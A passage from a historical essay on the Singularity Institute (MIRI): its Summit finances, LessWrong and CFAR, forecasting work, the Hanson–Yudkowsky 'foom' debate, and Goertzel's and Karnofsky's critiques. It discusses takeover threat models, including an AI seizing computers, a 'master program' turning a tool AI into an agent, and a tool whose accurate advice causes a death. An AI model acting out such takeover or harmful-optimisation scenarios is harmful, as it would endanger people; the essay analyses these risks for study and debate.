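| 2011 | New York | Jaan Tallinn, the quiz champion Ken Jennings, David Ferrucci of IBM |
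| 2012 | San Francisco | The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Steven Pinker, the animal scientist Temple Grandin |

Some of these speakers worked professionally on the dangers of AI, but many did not. The programmes covered ageing, brain research and robotics as well as the institute's own subject. That breadth brought in an audience, which MIRI put at about 1,000 people in a strategic plan of August 2011. It also meant that a famous speaker's presence was weak evidence of support, and Karnofsky remarked that few of the speakers explicitly endorsed the institute's mission.

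The institute appears to have been charging admission to the Singularity Summit by 2007, although Reinhart wrote that the event was free until 2008. In *The Singularity Summit 2007*, Emerson (2007) offered tickets for $50, a price he said the institute had kept low to attract a large audience. Emerson is the better authority because he was selling the tickets, and Reinhart's own account of the tax returns has income from the Summit starting in 2007.

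The 2007 Summit cost $101,577. At $50 a ticket, the institute would have needed more than 2,000 paying visitors to cover that, so the conference probably lost money unless sponsors made up the difference. Higher fees and sponsorship later covered the costs. The 2010 Summit made a surplus, and the staff described the event to Karnofsky as slightly profitable. The tax returns list programme income, which Reinhart says came entirely from the Summit, of $158,891 in 2010, $282,134 in 2011 (about 30 per cent of the institute's total income) and $295,086 in 2012.

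The Summit raised less money for the institute than those figures suggest, because most of the income went on running it. An advertisement for the 2010 event on the website of the Lifeboat Foundation, another non-profit concerned with existential risk, said that tickets were tax-deductible donations and that almost all of the money would support research and academic work. This is hard to reconcile with the conference's small surplus. The claim could be true in a narrow sense if sponsors paid nearly all the costs, leaving the ticket money for research.

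Reinhart defended the Summit for the publicity it brought. Magazines and newspapers covered it, and recordings reached hundreds of thousands of people online. He thought this made strange ideas more familiar, so experts who had feared ridicule might be more willing to work on them. This is plausible, and the conference did bring AI researchers and donors together. But he had no count of researchers who had changed their work because of it, and he conceded that success was hard to measure when most of the benefits came later.

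Singularity University, a Californian organisation that Kurzweil had co-founded to teach people about fast-moving technologies, announced in December 2012 that it had acquired the Summit. Under Muehlhauser, the institute was moving from public outreach to research, and it lost little by giving up an event that made such a small profit. The conference also took up much staff time, including that of Willey, the chief operating officer, who had been its executive producer for three years. Joshua Fox, a supporter, praised the sale on LessWrong for letting the institute concentrate on AI safety. Others feared that the Summit would lose its emphasis on long-term thinking. Anissimov, who had handled publicity, left the institute in January 2013.

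The price paid for the Summit is uncertain. The institute received $332,324 from asset sales in 2012 and $365,806 in 2013. The timing fits payments for the Summit, but ProPublica's summary does not identify the assets. In 2013 programme income fell to $1,203 and total spending fell by $612,000. The fall in spending was about twice the Summit's income the year before, so the end of the conference is unlikely to explain all of it. The payroll had also shrunk by about $127,000, and the institute had moved its training work into a separate organisation.

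### From a blog to a house in Santa Clara

That training work grew out of Yudkowsky's belief that people needed to learn to think more clearly before they could help. In 2003, the year he was planning his book on rationality, he published *An Intuitive Explanation of Bayesian Reasoning*, an online introduction to the mathematics of changing one's mind. Its main example concerns breast cancer. Suppose that 1 per cent of the women who attend routine screening have cancer, that the test detects 80 per cent of those cases, and that it also gives a false alarm for 9.6 per cent of healthy women. If a woman tests positive, the chance that she has cancer is:

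(0.01 × 0.8) ÷ (0.01 × 0.8 + 0.99 × 0.096) ≈ 0.078

The answer is just under 8 per cent, because there are so many more healthy women that their false positives far outnumber the true positives. Most people guess a much higher figure, and Yudkowsky reported that most doctors did too.

Robin Hanson, the economist from the mailing-list debates, started the blog *Overcoming Bias* in November 2006 to discuss mistakes of this kind. Yudkowsky became one of its main writers. In April 2009 he finished the Sequences, a series of several hundred posts on subjects such as evidence, the meaning of words, self-deception and morality. The series included the posts about his own early mistakes.

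The Sequences prepared readers for the argument about AI, even in essays that didn't mention it. No experiment could show what a superintelligence would do, so anyone who took the question seriously had to be willing to follow a chain of reasoning to an unfamiliar conclusion, which the Sequences taught people to do. They also warned against imagining other minds as human ones, which is a large part of the case for orthogonality. The mathematics of the cancer example is harder to apply to AI. It relies on the test's false alarm rate, which doctors can measure, and nobody had comparable figures for machines more intelligent than people.

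In February 2009 Yudkowsky opened LessWrong, where readers could publish their own posts. A year later he began serialising a novel, *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality*, in which Harry investigates magic as a scientist would. It ran until March 2015 and reached people who would not have read an essay on probability.

The institute next brought readers to California. It had started a summer intern programme in 2008, and 15 LessWrong readers spent the summer of 2009 in a house in Santa Clara, working on projects to reduce existential risk (Salamon, 2009, *Call for new SIAI Visiting Fellows*). The institute now wanted people to come at any time of year, work with its staff and think about what to do with their lives. Salamon wrote of her own time with the group, "It felt like I was learning to think."

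By early 2011 the programme cost about $15,000 a month. Most fellows received only room and board, while Peter de Blanc, Steve Rayhawk and Jasen Murray, who ran it, also received $1,500 a month each. Fellows were trying to model friendliness and formalise a theory of how an ideal agent should make decisions. They also discussed why people have seen no sign of civilisations elsewhere, and what this might imply about humanity's chances of reaching other stars.

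The institute ended the programme in that form in March 2011 and replaced it that summer with a "Rationality Bootcamp", which focused more on teaching people to reason and less on research. A small team that had been calling itself the Rationality Group then became a separate organisation for this teaching, the Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR), which the institute announced in its progress report for April 2012. Its founders included Salamon, Julia Galef, Michael Smith and Andrew Critch. CFAR ran public workshops on reasoning and decision-making, which left the institute free to concentrate on AI.

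### Did the essays find researchers?

There is good evidence that the essays reached readers with money or influence. According to the timeline, at least four of the institute's major donors in 2013 first came across it through the Harry Potter novel. Reinhart read about the fellows and the boot camp on LessWrong, promised to pay for somebody to attend a shorter version of the camp, then studied the accounts and decided to give more. Even Karnofsky, who was not persuaded, wrote in GiveWell's *Singularity Summit* that he knew of the issue only from LessWrong, *Overcoming Bias* and talking to Vassar.

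The essays were also cheap. At Yudkowsky's 2011 salary, his time from the launch of *Overcoming Bias* to the end of the Sequences would have cost the institute less than $200,000, even counting his other work in those years. The institute had no university department of Friendly AI to recruit from, but someone who had read hundreds of posts on their own initiative was probably interested and able to follow an abstract argument, and would need little introduction. A bigger drawback than the expense was that the essays took time Yudkowsky could have spent working on safe goals. He had thought about that problem longer than anyone else at the institute, but he spent much of his time from 2006 to 2009 on essays mainly about other subjects.

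Less is recorded about the visiting fellows. Many of them had first come across the institute's ideas on LessWrong, and some stayed. De Blanc was a visiting fellow in 2009, when he wrote a paper on expected utility for an idealised AI, and a research fellow by 2011. Murray told Karnofsky that the programme had "almost paid for itself" through donations. If it ran all year at $15,000 a month, it cost $180,000, so the donations it brought in would have had to be close to a quarter of everything people gave to the institute in 2010. One or two rich visitors could have given that much, but Murray was describing his own programme and gave no figures. Some of those donors might also have given without it.

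Reinhart reproduced the institute's list of papers and talks by its fellows in 2009. It contains five papers, four of them presented at conferences on computing and philosophy in Europe and Asia. Shulman wrote or co-wrote three of the five. He had taken part in one of Yudkowsky's AI role-plays in August 2005, more than a year before *Overcoming Bias* existed, so the institute cannot have found him through the essays. Salamon and Anissimov, who helped to write another, were on the staff. Four of the talks took place at the institute's own Summit, and two of those were by Goertzel and Yudkowsky, who were not visiting fellows. The list does not show that the new route was already producing research, though LessWrong was less than a year old and it would be unfair to expect much from its readers by then.

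Critics worry that this way of recruiting selected people for agreement. Someone who disliked Yudkowsky's style or his main assumptions would probably stop reading long before applying for a fellowship. Those who applied shared a vocabulary and a set of favourite examples, and the people who judged their ability had learned from the same essays. In Santa Clara they also lived together, so a newcomer who came to doubt the argument about AI risked losing friends and a home as well as a project. Reinhart, who was sympathetic, admitted that the institute's concerns appealed strongly only to "our kind", meaning people like the readers of LessWrong.

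Still, the community was fairly open to critics. Anyone could read the essays and comment on them. Hanson gave Yudkowsky his first large audience and kept disputing his account of the intelligence explosion on the same blog. When Karnofsky published his long critique of the institute in 2012, he posted it on LessWrong. The weakness was in how readers became researchers. Sceptics could easily join the discussion, but the institute was much less likely to offer them a room or a salary, and it had few outside specialists to judge whether its recruits were doing good work.

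The institute thought it had to do more than wait for readers. In its August 2011 plan, it proposed to visit universities, get to know professors who taught relevant subjects, and look for candidates at the International Mathematical Olympiad and in programming contests such as TopCoder. These contests test ability regardless of a contestant's views on AI, and the institute could then use the essays to interest people who had done well in them.

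CFAR later helped the institute find researchers. In the summer of 2015 it ran a fellows programme for the institute, which by then had a list of mathematical problems for the fellows to work on. The grant-maker Open Philanthropy had doubts about CFAR's management and thought CFAR had improved only a little in two years. It saw the summer programme as a possible exception, which it understood had been relatively successful at finding staff for the institute.

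## Forecasting and strategy research

In 1999 Yudkowsky aimed to build a seed AI by 2010, a deadline he based on the weapons he feared. Ten years later, the institute's staff were asking when anyone was likely to build a machine with human-level ability, and how fast it would improve after that.

### The Uncertain Future

Most forecasters of AI told a single story about what would happen. A story becomes less likely with every step it needs, although people tend to find detailed stories more convincing. If five steps each have an 80 per cent chance, the chance of all five is 33 per cent. *Changing the Frame of AI Futurism* (Rayhawk, Salamon and colleagues, 2009), presented at a conference in Spain, offered an alternative called The Uncertain Future, a website that asked users for their own probabilities and calculated what followed from them.

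The site's first question was whether human-level AI was possible at all. "Human-level" meant able to solve problems and pursue goals about as well as a person, with or without consciousness or a sense of humour. The next questions were about "neuromorphic" AI, a software copy of the brain detailed enough to work even if the programmers did not fully understand it. Users estimated how long computing power would keep getting cheaper, how much of it such a copy would need, how much money the best-funded project would have, and when neuroscience would be advanced enough to make the copy possible. Further questions covered AI built without copying the brain, nuclear war, other disasters, and ways of making researchers more intelligent.

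For most of these, users gave a best guess and a measure of their uncertainty, which the site turned into a curve. They could also load a ready-made curve based on a well-known person's remarks. The AI pioneer John McCarthy had said that human-level AI might take five years or 500, though he doubted it would take that long. The site's curve for him centred on about 2150, with roughly a two-thirds chance of a date between 2076 and 2266. On the site's interpretation, the philosopher John Searle gave a 5 per cent chance that human-level AI was possible, and the physicist Stephen Hawking gave 90 per cent.

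*A5 Math*, one of the site's technical notes, gives the first step of the calculation. The chance that neuromorphic AI exists in a given year is the chance that AI is possible, times the chance that the hardware is good enough, times the chance that people know enough about the brain. The hardware is good enough if an AI project can afford the computing power it needs. For example, a project with $100 million that needs 10¹⁷ operations per second must be able to buy 10⁹ operations per second for each dollar.

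The other kind of AI comes next, and *A6 Math* subtracts the overlap so as not to count twice the cases in which both kinds exist. The model then allows for faster research. According to *A9 Math*, it starts from 100,000 researchers and counts "research years" instead of calendar years. If better drugs made everybody half as productive again for ten years, those ten years would count as fifteen. Here is a run for the year 2040, with invented numbers:

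| Step | Calculation | Chance by 2040 |
|---|---|---|
| Neuromorphic AI | 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.5 | 0.36 |
| AI of either kind, if the other kind has a chance of 0.25 | 0.36 + 0.25 − 0.36 × 0.25 | 0.52 |
| AI after five extra research years | Use the figure for 2045 | 0.60 |
| Nuclear war or another disaster, at 0.10 each | 0.10 + 0.10 − 0.10 × 0.10 | 0.19 |
| AI or a disaster | 0.60 + 0.19 − 0.60 × 0.19 | 0.68 |

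The last line follows *A10 Math*, which gives the chance that something has ended "business as usual". The total of 68 percentage points combines three very different futures. AI without a disaster accounts for 49 points, a disaster without AI for 8, and both for 11. If both happen, it matters a great deal which comes first.

The method also treats the inputs as independent, a weakness that The Uncertain Future's *Frequently Asked Questions* acknowledged. If a working copy of the brain has to include every neuron, it will need both more computing power and more neuroscience. If, in the run above, the neuroscience is ready only in futures where the hardware is ready too, the first line becomes 0.9 × 0.5, or 0.45 instead of 0.36. The research years are even more doubtful, because the model treats a million researchers working for one year as equal to a thousand working for a thousand years,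 although a lot of research can't start until other research is finished.

Rayhawk and colleagues gave no forecast and called the site an early trial. The site was probably most useful for locating disagreements. Two people who expect AI in different decades may find that they agree about hardware and disagree only about neuroscience, which they can then discuss. But the model covered only the period before AI arrived, so it couldn't help estimate how fast the AI would improve.

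### Past predictions, and an argument without a date

The institute also studied how well earlier forecasters had done. Jonathan Wang and Brian Potter collected 257 predictions about AI for the institute, and in 2012 Stuart Armstrong of the Future of Humanity Institute and Kaj Sotala of the Singularity Institute analysed them. Armstrong and Sotala separated forecasts of dates from other predictions, such as the claim that AI that is easy to copy and cheap to run would cause mass unemployment. This left 95 predictions of when human-level AI would arrive, the earliest from around 1950.

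Armstrong and Sotala reduced each prediction to a single year. They took the middle of any range, so "between 2020 and 2040" became 2030. If a forecaster named a year by which AI had a 50 per cent chance of arriving, they used that year. The resulting dates were decades apart, even among people writing at about the same time. More than a third of the forecasters predicted that AI would arrive in 15 to 25 years, the most common answer. Armstrong and Sotala found no support for the popular suspicion that forecasters put the arrival of AI just before their own expected deaths.

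They had reason to expect poor forecasts, because experts generally judge best when they soon find out whether they were right, as weather forecasters do, and nobody has had that practice with the first human-level AI. In their best-known finding, they reported that experts' predictions looked just like those of non-experts, and like earlier predictions that had already failed.

The comparison with non-experts rested on a spreadsheet error. In 2016 Katja Grace of AI Impacts, a forecasting project housed at the institute, noticed that the published data didn't record who was an expert. Armstrong and Sotala had instead used a column about how each forecaster had reached the date, where one possible entry was "expert authority". They agreed this was a mistake. When AI Impacts sorted the forecasters by occupation, it did find differences. People working on general AI expected it substantially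 sooner than other AI researchers did. Futurists were about as optimistic as the people working on general AI, and everybody else was more pessimistic than the AI researchers.

These differences don't show that any of the groups knew more. People who expect general AI soon are more likely to choose to work on it, so their optimism may have led them to become experts. The wide spread of dates didn't depend on the faulty column, so it's still a good reason not to rely heavily on any one forecaster. Grace could find the error only because the authors had published their data.

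If nobody could predict the date well, the institute needed an argument that worked without one. Muehlhauser (2012), writing with Salamon, offered this in a chapter for an academic book on the Singularity. They made three claims:

1. There is a substantial chance that people will create human-level AI before 2100.
2. If they do, there is a good chance that an intelligence explosion will follow and produce vastly superhuman AI.
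3. An uncontrolled explosion could destroy everything people value, while a controlled one could benefit humanity enormously.

They declined to tell a detailed story about the future, for the same reason as Rayhawk and colleagues. They also didn't assume that the number of transistors on a computer chip would keep doubling about every two years, the trend known as Moore's law. The chapter surveyed things that might delay AI, such as a war or running out of easy discoveries, and things that might speed it up, such as better algorithms and larger datasets.

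The survey based its second claim mainly on the advantages a digital mind would have over a human one. It could run on more hardware, think faster, copy itself and edit its own code. These are good reasons to expect a machine that reaches human ability to go past it, but they don't show that it would do so quickly, which Good had not shown either. The first claim is also vague enough that hardly anything could refute it before 2100. The survey brought the institute's case together for academic readers, but its second claim repeated one side of an argument that Yudkowsky had been having with Hanson since 2008.

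### Hanson and Yudkowsky

Hanson and Yudkowsky exchanged posts on *Overcoming Bias* in June 2008, then debated at length from November. The institute later published the whole argument, with a transcript of their 2011 live debate, as *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013). "Foom" was their word for an AI suddenly becoming vastly more capable. The mathematician Haggstrom (2013) summarised the two positions. Hanson expected people to copy human brains into software and then make cheap copies, which would quickly transform the economy. Yudkowsky thought it more likely that an AI would improve itself until it could take over the world, perhaps within weeks or even hours.

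Hanson thought growth could speed up sharply, but he doubted that one small team could keep most of the gains. He estimated that the world economy doubled roughly every 250,000 years among hunter-gatherers, every 1,000 years under farming and every 15 years under industry. Another jump of that size would cut the doubling time to between three and twelve weeks. An economy that doubled every month would be about 4,000 times larger after a year.

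Hanson asked readers whether they would invest in UberTool, an imaginary company that makes tools for improving its own tools. It plans to keep its best inventions secret until it's productive enough to emerge and dominate most industries. The closest real case he knew was Douglas Engelbart, who saw in 1962 that computers could help people build better computer tools. In 1968 Engelbart's team demonstrated the mouse, video conferencing and linked documents, but it lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and never came close to dominating any industry. Hanson argued that a few big insights are rarely enough, because useful tools also need thousands of small ones, which usually come from a large community of builders and users.

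He also listed conditions that widen or narrow a winner's lead over its competitors. A lead grows if each win makes the next one easier, or if quality depends on a few crucial choices. It shrinks if rivals can copy each other, use common standards or need each other's products. The earliest form of life seems to have wiped out every alternative, but the gains from farming and industry spread much more widely, which he attributed mainly to information leaking more easily. Yudkowsky accepted the list and added to it, arguing for example that an AI that seized badly defended computers could then defend them against other AIs.

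Yudkowsky's main reply was that Engelbart's tools had not improved Engelbart's brain. He argued that throughout history, inventions have accumulated while the process that produces them has stayed almost the same. Natural selection produces better animals but hardly ever changes how natural selection works, and scientists still have the same kind of brain as the first farmers. An AI that could rewrite its own code would remove this "protected" level. Each improvement would also improve the AI's ability to make further improvements, so past growth would be a poor guide. He was willing to rely on past trends where the brain stayed much the same. If drugs added a few IQ points at a time, for example, he could believe that the economy would double about every seven years.

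Yudkowsky considered the possibility that each increase in intelligence would require exponentially more work. He answered that natural selection had put roughly constant pressure on our ancestors, yet human intelligence had not needed exponentially more time for each increase. This is some evidence against a barrier below the human level. It is much weaker evidence about progress above that level, or about a machine that has to understand its own design, which natural selection never had to do. Yudkowsky himself called the argument reasoning by analogy.

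Hanson then compared the theory with history. If changes to the inventing process matter most, they should coincide with the largest jumps in growth. He counted five main events in the early fossil record, and perhaps two of them fitted the theory. Yudkowsky had named writing and science as major changes of this kind, but few early farmers could write, and what people wrote did little for farming. Hanson guessed that industry came from networks of specialists, since scientific ways of thinking had appeared many times before without much effect. He added that an AI able to change its own design might lack the wisdom to change it usefully.

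Yudkowsky complained that Hanson was reading too much into his remarks, and admitted that he hadn't thought to count farming as a major innovation. Hanson asked why, if such changes had not caused past speed-ups, anyone should expect one to do so in the future. Yudkowsky could say that a mind able to rewrite itself completely has no precedent, but then history can neither support nor refute his theory. Hanson's method has the opposite weakness, since it relies on three past transitions and assumes that the next will resemble them.

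Hanson and Yudkowsky disagreed partly about evidence. Hanson wanted to use general ideas about innovation that social scientists had already tested on many cases. Yudkowsky thought the growth curves were the wrong measure because they tracked output over time rather than how much a given amount of intelligence could produce.

If one project might suddenly pull ahead of everyone else, somebody has to solve the problem of its AI's goals beforehand, but if the gains spread across many projects, people can study early systems and fix them as they go. Hanson later estimated a chance of about 1 per cent that a very small group's AI would explode in capability and destroy the world, which he still thought justified some precautions. For AI of all kinds, including brain copies, he gave a range of 1 to 50 per cent. But he didn't fully share the institute's aim. In *Foom Justifies AI Risk Efforts Now*,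 he pointed out that every generation has slowly lost control of the world to the next, and he doubted that permanent control over our successors was worth pursuing.

### Returns on cognitive reinvestment

In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky (2013) tried to state the disagreement more exactly. He thought it depended on the returns on "cognitive reinvestment", meaning how much intelligence an AI gains each time it uses its intelligence to get faster hardware or a better design. It can then use what it gains in the next round.

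Suppose an AI starts with an ability of 100, on some scale, and its first round of redesign adds 10 points. Let r be the size of each gain divided by the size of the one before:

| r | After 1 round | After 10 rounds | After 30 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 110 | 120 | 120 |
| 1 | 110 | 200 | 400 |
| 1.2 | 110 | 360 | About 11,900 |

If r is 0.5, the AI keeps improving itself forever but never gets past 120. If r is 1.2, it eventually far exceeds its starting level. The first round is the same whatever the value of r, so watching an AI improve itself once wouldn't show which case applied.

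The length of each round matters too, because a more capable AI may finish the next one sooner. Suppose the first round takes a year and each later round takes 10 per cent less time than the one before. In theory, the AI would complete infinitely many rounds in ten years. With r at 1, its ability would grow without limit, although each gain is no larger than the last. With r at 0.5, its ability would still only reach 120, but sooner. In reality, r would probably change along the way, and faster thinking doesn't speed up some work much, such as building a chip factory.

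Yudkowsky discussed several kinds of evidence about these returns, including human evolution, Moore's law and the progress of chess programs. He proposed that each side write down its curve of returns and say which alternatives history had already ruled out. This was an advance on the 2008 debate because it asked both sides to make claims that evidence could contradict. But it was a proposal for the next step in research, and he left most of that work to others. He also had no agreed unit for intelligence. An AI that wins twice as many chess games, for example, isn't necessarily twice as good at designing AI.

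Later researchers have taken up the same question with real systems to study. *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* starts from the fact that AI companies increasingly use AI to speed up AI research. It uses r for the number of times AI software doubles in effectiveness when the total research effort doubles. If AI does all the research and r stays above 1, each doubling comes sooner than the last. The time it takes to train a new system could stop the doublings from coming ever faster. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* allows for three outcomes: an explosion, a speed-up by some fixed multiple, and gains that quickly fizzle out.

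A company's figures for how much code or research its AI produces can't settle the matter alone, because the share could be high in all three cases. Settling it would also require evidence on whether each gain in ability makes the next one larger or quicker. The use of AI in AI research fits Yudkowsky's expectation that machines would help to design their successors. But the setting, with large companies competing, is closer to the one Hanson described than to a small team with one crucial idea. Yudkowsky has conceded that deep learning, which trains large neural networks on huge amounts of data, scaled and generalised in the 2010s much faster and earlier than his arguments to Hanson had suggested. Hanson did no better on that point, since he had defended Cyc, a project to give a computer common sense by having people write down millions of facts.

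## Outside criticism and the institute's replies

Hanson disputed how fast an AI would improve. Ben Goertzel and Holden Karnofsky questioned the institute's whole case. Goertzel had been its research director, and Karnofsky had to tell GiveWell's readers whether to give it money.

### Goertzel and the "Scary Idea"

In 2010 Goertzel described his AI project on his blog, and people influenced by the institute left many comments hoping it would fail. One told him that going ahead without being completely sure it was safe was "committing the Holocaust". He replied on 29 October with *The Singularity Institute's Scary Idea (and Why I Don't Buy It)*, which IEET, a think tank on the ethics of new technology, also published.

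Goertzel used the name "Scary Idea" for the claim that anyone who moves towards general AI without a provably safe design is highly likely to wipe out the human race. He accepted that AI might do this in the worst case, but he rejected "highly likely". He had at least skimmed everything Yudkowsky had written on the subject without finding a clear argument for the claim, so he put one together himself. It included the familiar claims that few possible minds would be friendly to people and that an AI might improve itself too quickly for anyone to stop it. He also included the claims that an AI whose values are only roughly human may soon lose all respect for those values, and that a rapidly improving AI will probably not respect people's right to exist unless it starts from a provably safe design.

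Goertzel found it plausible that a mind picked at random would be unfriendly, but he was much more doubtful about the rest of the institute's argument. He thought human values were fairly robust, because they had changed a great deal over time and taken many forms. He considered a sudden leap in AI ability possible but very unlikely until some system had obviously matched a highly intelligent person, and he had no strong sense of how such a leap would turn out.

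His point about values is weak, since all those changes happened in human brains and tell us little about a mind without one. But he was right to ask the institute to show more than a possibility, since it claimed that disaster was likely. In January 2012, Muehlhauser and Goertzel began *Muehlhauser-Goertzel Dialogue, Part 1* with what they agreed on, including that humanity was on a risky course. In a chapter that year, Muehlhauser and Salamon claimed only that an uncontrolled intelligence explosion *could* destroy everything people value, which Goertzel had already granted.

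He also doubted that anyone could prove an AI safe. A proof about a real computer depends on the laws of physics, which scientists revise, and nobody knew how to turn "safe" into a goal precise enough to prove anything about. He suspected that any highly intelligent system with a realistic amount of computing power would have to be somewhat unpredictable. He thought his own design, GOLEM, came closer to provable safety than anything the institute had published, but it needed far too much computing power to build.

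Goertzel wanted to study early systems such as artificial toddlers and robot butlers. Humanity could then decide whether to go on, pause, or build an "AGI Nanny" to watch over everyone. Engineers normally learn this way, but it works only if the harmless systems arrive well before the dangerous ones and behave enough like them. Goertzel's plan therefore relied on his view that progress would be gradual. The institute feared such experiments because it held the opposite view.

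### GiveWell starts asking questions

When Karnofsky spoke to the institute's staff in February 2011, he asked about budgets and salaries, but also why such important claims had won so few impressive endorsements and why the institute didn't test itself by aiming for achievements that outsiders would recognise. He gave his own opinion of the argument little weight at the time because he thought he might not understand the subject. In its post on the Singularity Summit, GiveWell said that AI carried enormous risks and benefits and deserved serious discussion, but that the institute was not a strong opportunity for donors.

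Karnofsky then took his doubts to Jaan Tallinn, one of the institute's main supporters. Dario Amodei, who later co-founded the AI company Anthropic, joined their phone call on 10 May 2011. Karnofsky compared some of the institute's work to designing Facebook before anyone had built the internet. Tallinn answered that he put the chance of everyone dying in an AI disaster at 10 per cent or more. He compared the situation to having a terminal disease or a bomb to defuse, so he thought doing nothing was much worse than starting too early.

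Amodei doubted that they knew enough to talk about defusing a bomb. He thought there might be no bomb, or that it might look so different from what they imagined that trying to defuse it would set it off. He also thought the concepts of "friendly" and "unfriendly" AI were vague enough that they might not apply to what actually happened.

The argument became more precise in the emails that followed, which Karnofsky and Tallinn published with the call. Karnofsky described an AI that worked like Google Maps, which recommends a route but doesn't drive the car. He wrote it out as a short program, which amounts to four steps:

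1. Work out from the user's request a function U that scores outcomes.
2. For each possible action a, predict the outcome o(a) from a fixed set of data.
3. Find the action with the highest U(o(a)).
4. Report that action to the user, with its likely consequences.

An agent would follow the same first three steps and then carry out the action. Karnofsky saw nothing in his version that would make the machine seize computers or rewrite itself. He agreed that this version would be enormously dangerous, but only because it would help its user get whatever the user wanted, including control of the world. Research on giving an AI safe goals would not protect against a malicious user.

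Tallinn replied that the missing step was trivial to add, because someone could connect a "master program" that kept asking the machine what to do next and then did it. In his example, the program repeatedly asks which data to send over the internet to reduce the oxygen in the atmosphere. He also worried about step 2, because a machine that predicts better than any human team might need to do a lot in the world to work out its answer. Karnofsky thought this confused predicting with acting, since people consider the results of an action without performing it.

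Late in June, Tallinn tried to state what Karnofsky had to believe to conclude that the institute's work was worthless. Karnofsky had to be at least 99 per cent sure that three conditions would all hold: the first general AI would be a tool of this kind, it would have no side effects, and nobody would use it to make another kind of AI. Tallinn put the probability of all three below 10 per cent just because there were so many "ands", and probably below 1 per cent after considering other evidence.

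Karnofsky said this was not exactly his position, though perhaps close enough for their purposes. He thought people using specialised AI would most likely make the institute's work obsolete before anyone built a general AI. Tallinn's test was also rather strict, because a donor with limited money doesn't need 99 per cent certainty that a project is useless before choosing a better one.

### A Friendly AI might still be fatal

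In *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, posted on LessWrong on 11 May 2012, Karnofsky (2012) wrote that GiveWell would not recommend the institute. He had discussed his doubts with many of its supporters and no longer thought they came from a layman's misunderstanding. He now believed that the institute's approach, if it had any effect, would make human extinction more likely.

He asked readers to suppose that the institute had built a superintelligence and had a proof that its goals were Friendly, and that 100 of the world's most intelligent and relevantly experienced people had checked the proof. He put the chance of disaster above 90 per cent if the institute then switched the machine on. The builders might have chosen the wrong values or translated the right ones badly. Even with the right goals, the machine might misunderstand the world in a way that showed up only after it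 had changed a great deal.

Karnofsky thought complex plans usually fail unless people can test them and learn from the results. His best evidence was a comment by Wei Dai about cryptography, which he quoted. Researchers prove that a code is secure, then discover that the proof is wrong or that they had defined "secure" badly. This still happens after decades of practice, and nobody would have decades to practise on a superintelligence.

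Yudkowsky replied in June that critics misunderstood the purpose of the proofs, and his answer applies to Goertzel as well. He thought the project had no chance without a proof that an AI's goals stay stable as it rewrites itself. Such a proof would give it a chance but would not guarantee safety, and he saw choosing the right thing to prove as most of the difficulty. He also asked how Karnofsky could know in advance that the best experts would miss something, since he thought human values were complicated but not infinitely so.

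That is a fair challenge to the 90 per cent figure, for which Karnofsky admitted he had no tight argument. It does not address the comparison with cryptography, where the problems are also finite and much simpler. In July, Muehlhauser replied that he agreed Friendly AI was extremely hard, and that the objection therefore depended on whether a safer alternative existed, since even a 10 per cent chance of success is worth having if every other approach is certain to fail.

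### Tools and agents

Karnofsky's alternative was the tool he had described to Tallinn. He said that practically all existing software could run as a tool, and complained that the institute simply assumed a general AI would be an agent. When he asked for an argument, people referred him to Omohundro's paper on basic AI drives, but that paper included the assumption in its definition of an AI as a system that has goals and acts to achieve them.

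He distinguished a tool from an AI that people lock in a box, like the one in Yudkowsky's role-plays. Unlike a boxed AI, a tool has no goals of its own, so it has no reason to deceive anyone and doesn't need to be restrained. It could also help its users study how to give an agent safe goals and test those goals before using them.

Karnofsky had heard three objections to building general AI as a tool rather than an agent. Some people thought a general AI would have to rewrite itself and would become an agent in the process. He answered that a tool could go through a fixed number of rounds of improvement, stop, and produce a better tool. Others thought it would have to act in order to gather data. He replied that it could list the data it needed and let people decide. Others expected somebody to build an agent anyway to gain power. Karnofsky thought anyone reckless enough to do that would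 ignore Friendliness theory too, so he saw security against such people as the remedy.

Yudkowsky's main reply was that "just make suggestions" is easy to say in English but very hard to turn into a safe program. Google Maps doesn't compare every possible route, and a general planner couldn't compare every possible action. The planner would have to search cleverly, so its suggestions would depend on how it searched as well as on what the user wanted. To beat people at really hard problems, it might have to do original research and write new programs.

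Reporting results to the user is another difficulty. If a machine recommends a DNA sequence that will make a cancer-curing protein, people may be unable to check the claim, so somebody has to specify what counts as a good explanation. Yudkowsky borrowed a commenter's example in which a patient asks for the cheapest way to get rid of a disease. The machine reports that death is certain, the patient commits suicide, and the disease is gone at no cost. The prediction was accurate, and the machine only printed a message.

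This shows that a tool can influence the world through its users if its program selects messages by their effects. Karnofsky's tool was supposed to choose an action first and then describe it honestly, so the example does not fit his design exactly. But "describe it honestly" was one of the parts he had not specified. Yudkowsky concluded that anyone building a safe tool would need much the same experts as anyone building a safe agent, and that the institute's work would be useful either way.

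Karnofsky and Yudkowsky continued in the comments by discussing AIXI, Marcus Hutter's mathematical description of an ideal general AI that would need unlimited computing power. Karnofsky suggested turning it into a tool that displayed its predictions. Yudkowsky answered that AIXI predicts only its own future inputs, using an enormous mixture of programs, and that nobody could tell what those programs represented, so there would be no readable picture of the world to display. Karnofsky replied that developers had often built useful displays for complicated software, and asked for examples where they had failed.

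Muehlhauser read a draft of the critique before Karnofsky published it and told him that his complaints were either correct or "incorrect but not addressed by SI in clear argumentative writing". He put tool AI in the second group. The institute thus conceded that it had not published an answer, but not that the idea was right. Yudkowsky thought the omission excusable because many respected researchers had proposed supposedly obvious solutions to the problem, hardly any of them had suggested tool AI, and the institute could not answer every proposal.

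### How many things have to be true?

Karnofsky also thought the institute's scenario needed too many specific things to happen. Its work would matter only if general AI arrived in a sudden jump, before specialised AI had changed the world or produced much better theories of safety. The scenario also assumed that an AI's intelligence could sensibly be separated from its goals. He argued that programmers judged Apple's assistant Siri by how helpful it was, so making such a system more intelligent might be the same job as making it do what people want. He thought there was a more than 90 per cent chance that the distinction between Friendly and Unfriendly AI would turn out to be irrelevant or nonsensical.

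Tallinn had made the same kind of argument against him a year earlier. Each thought the other's scenario was too specific, an objection that is easy to make when nobody knows how general AI will arrive.

In *Reply to Holden on the Singularity Institute* (Muehlhauser 2012), the institute argued more broadly that machines will eventually do most tasks, that they will not necessarily do what people like, and that research can improve the odds. This argument does not depend on a sudden jump or one particular design. Muehlhauser described the team the institute hoped to hire as general experts on AI risk who would also work out which research was likely to stay relevant.

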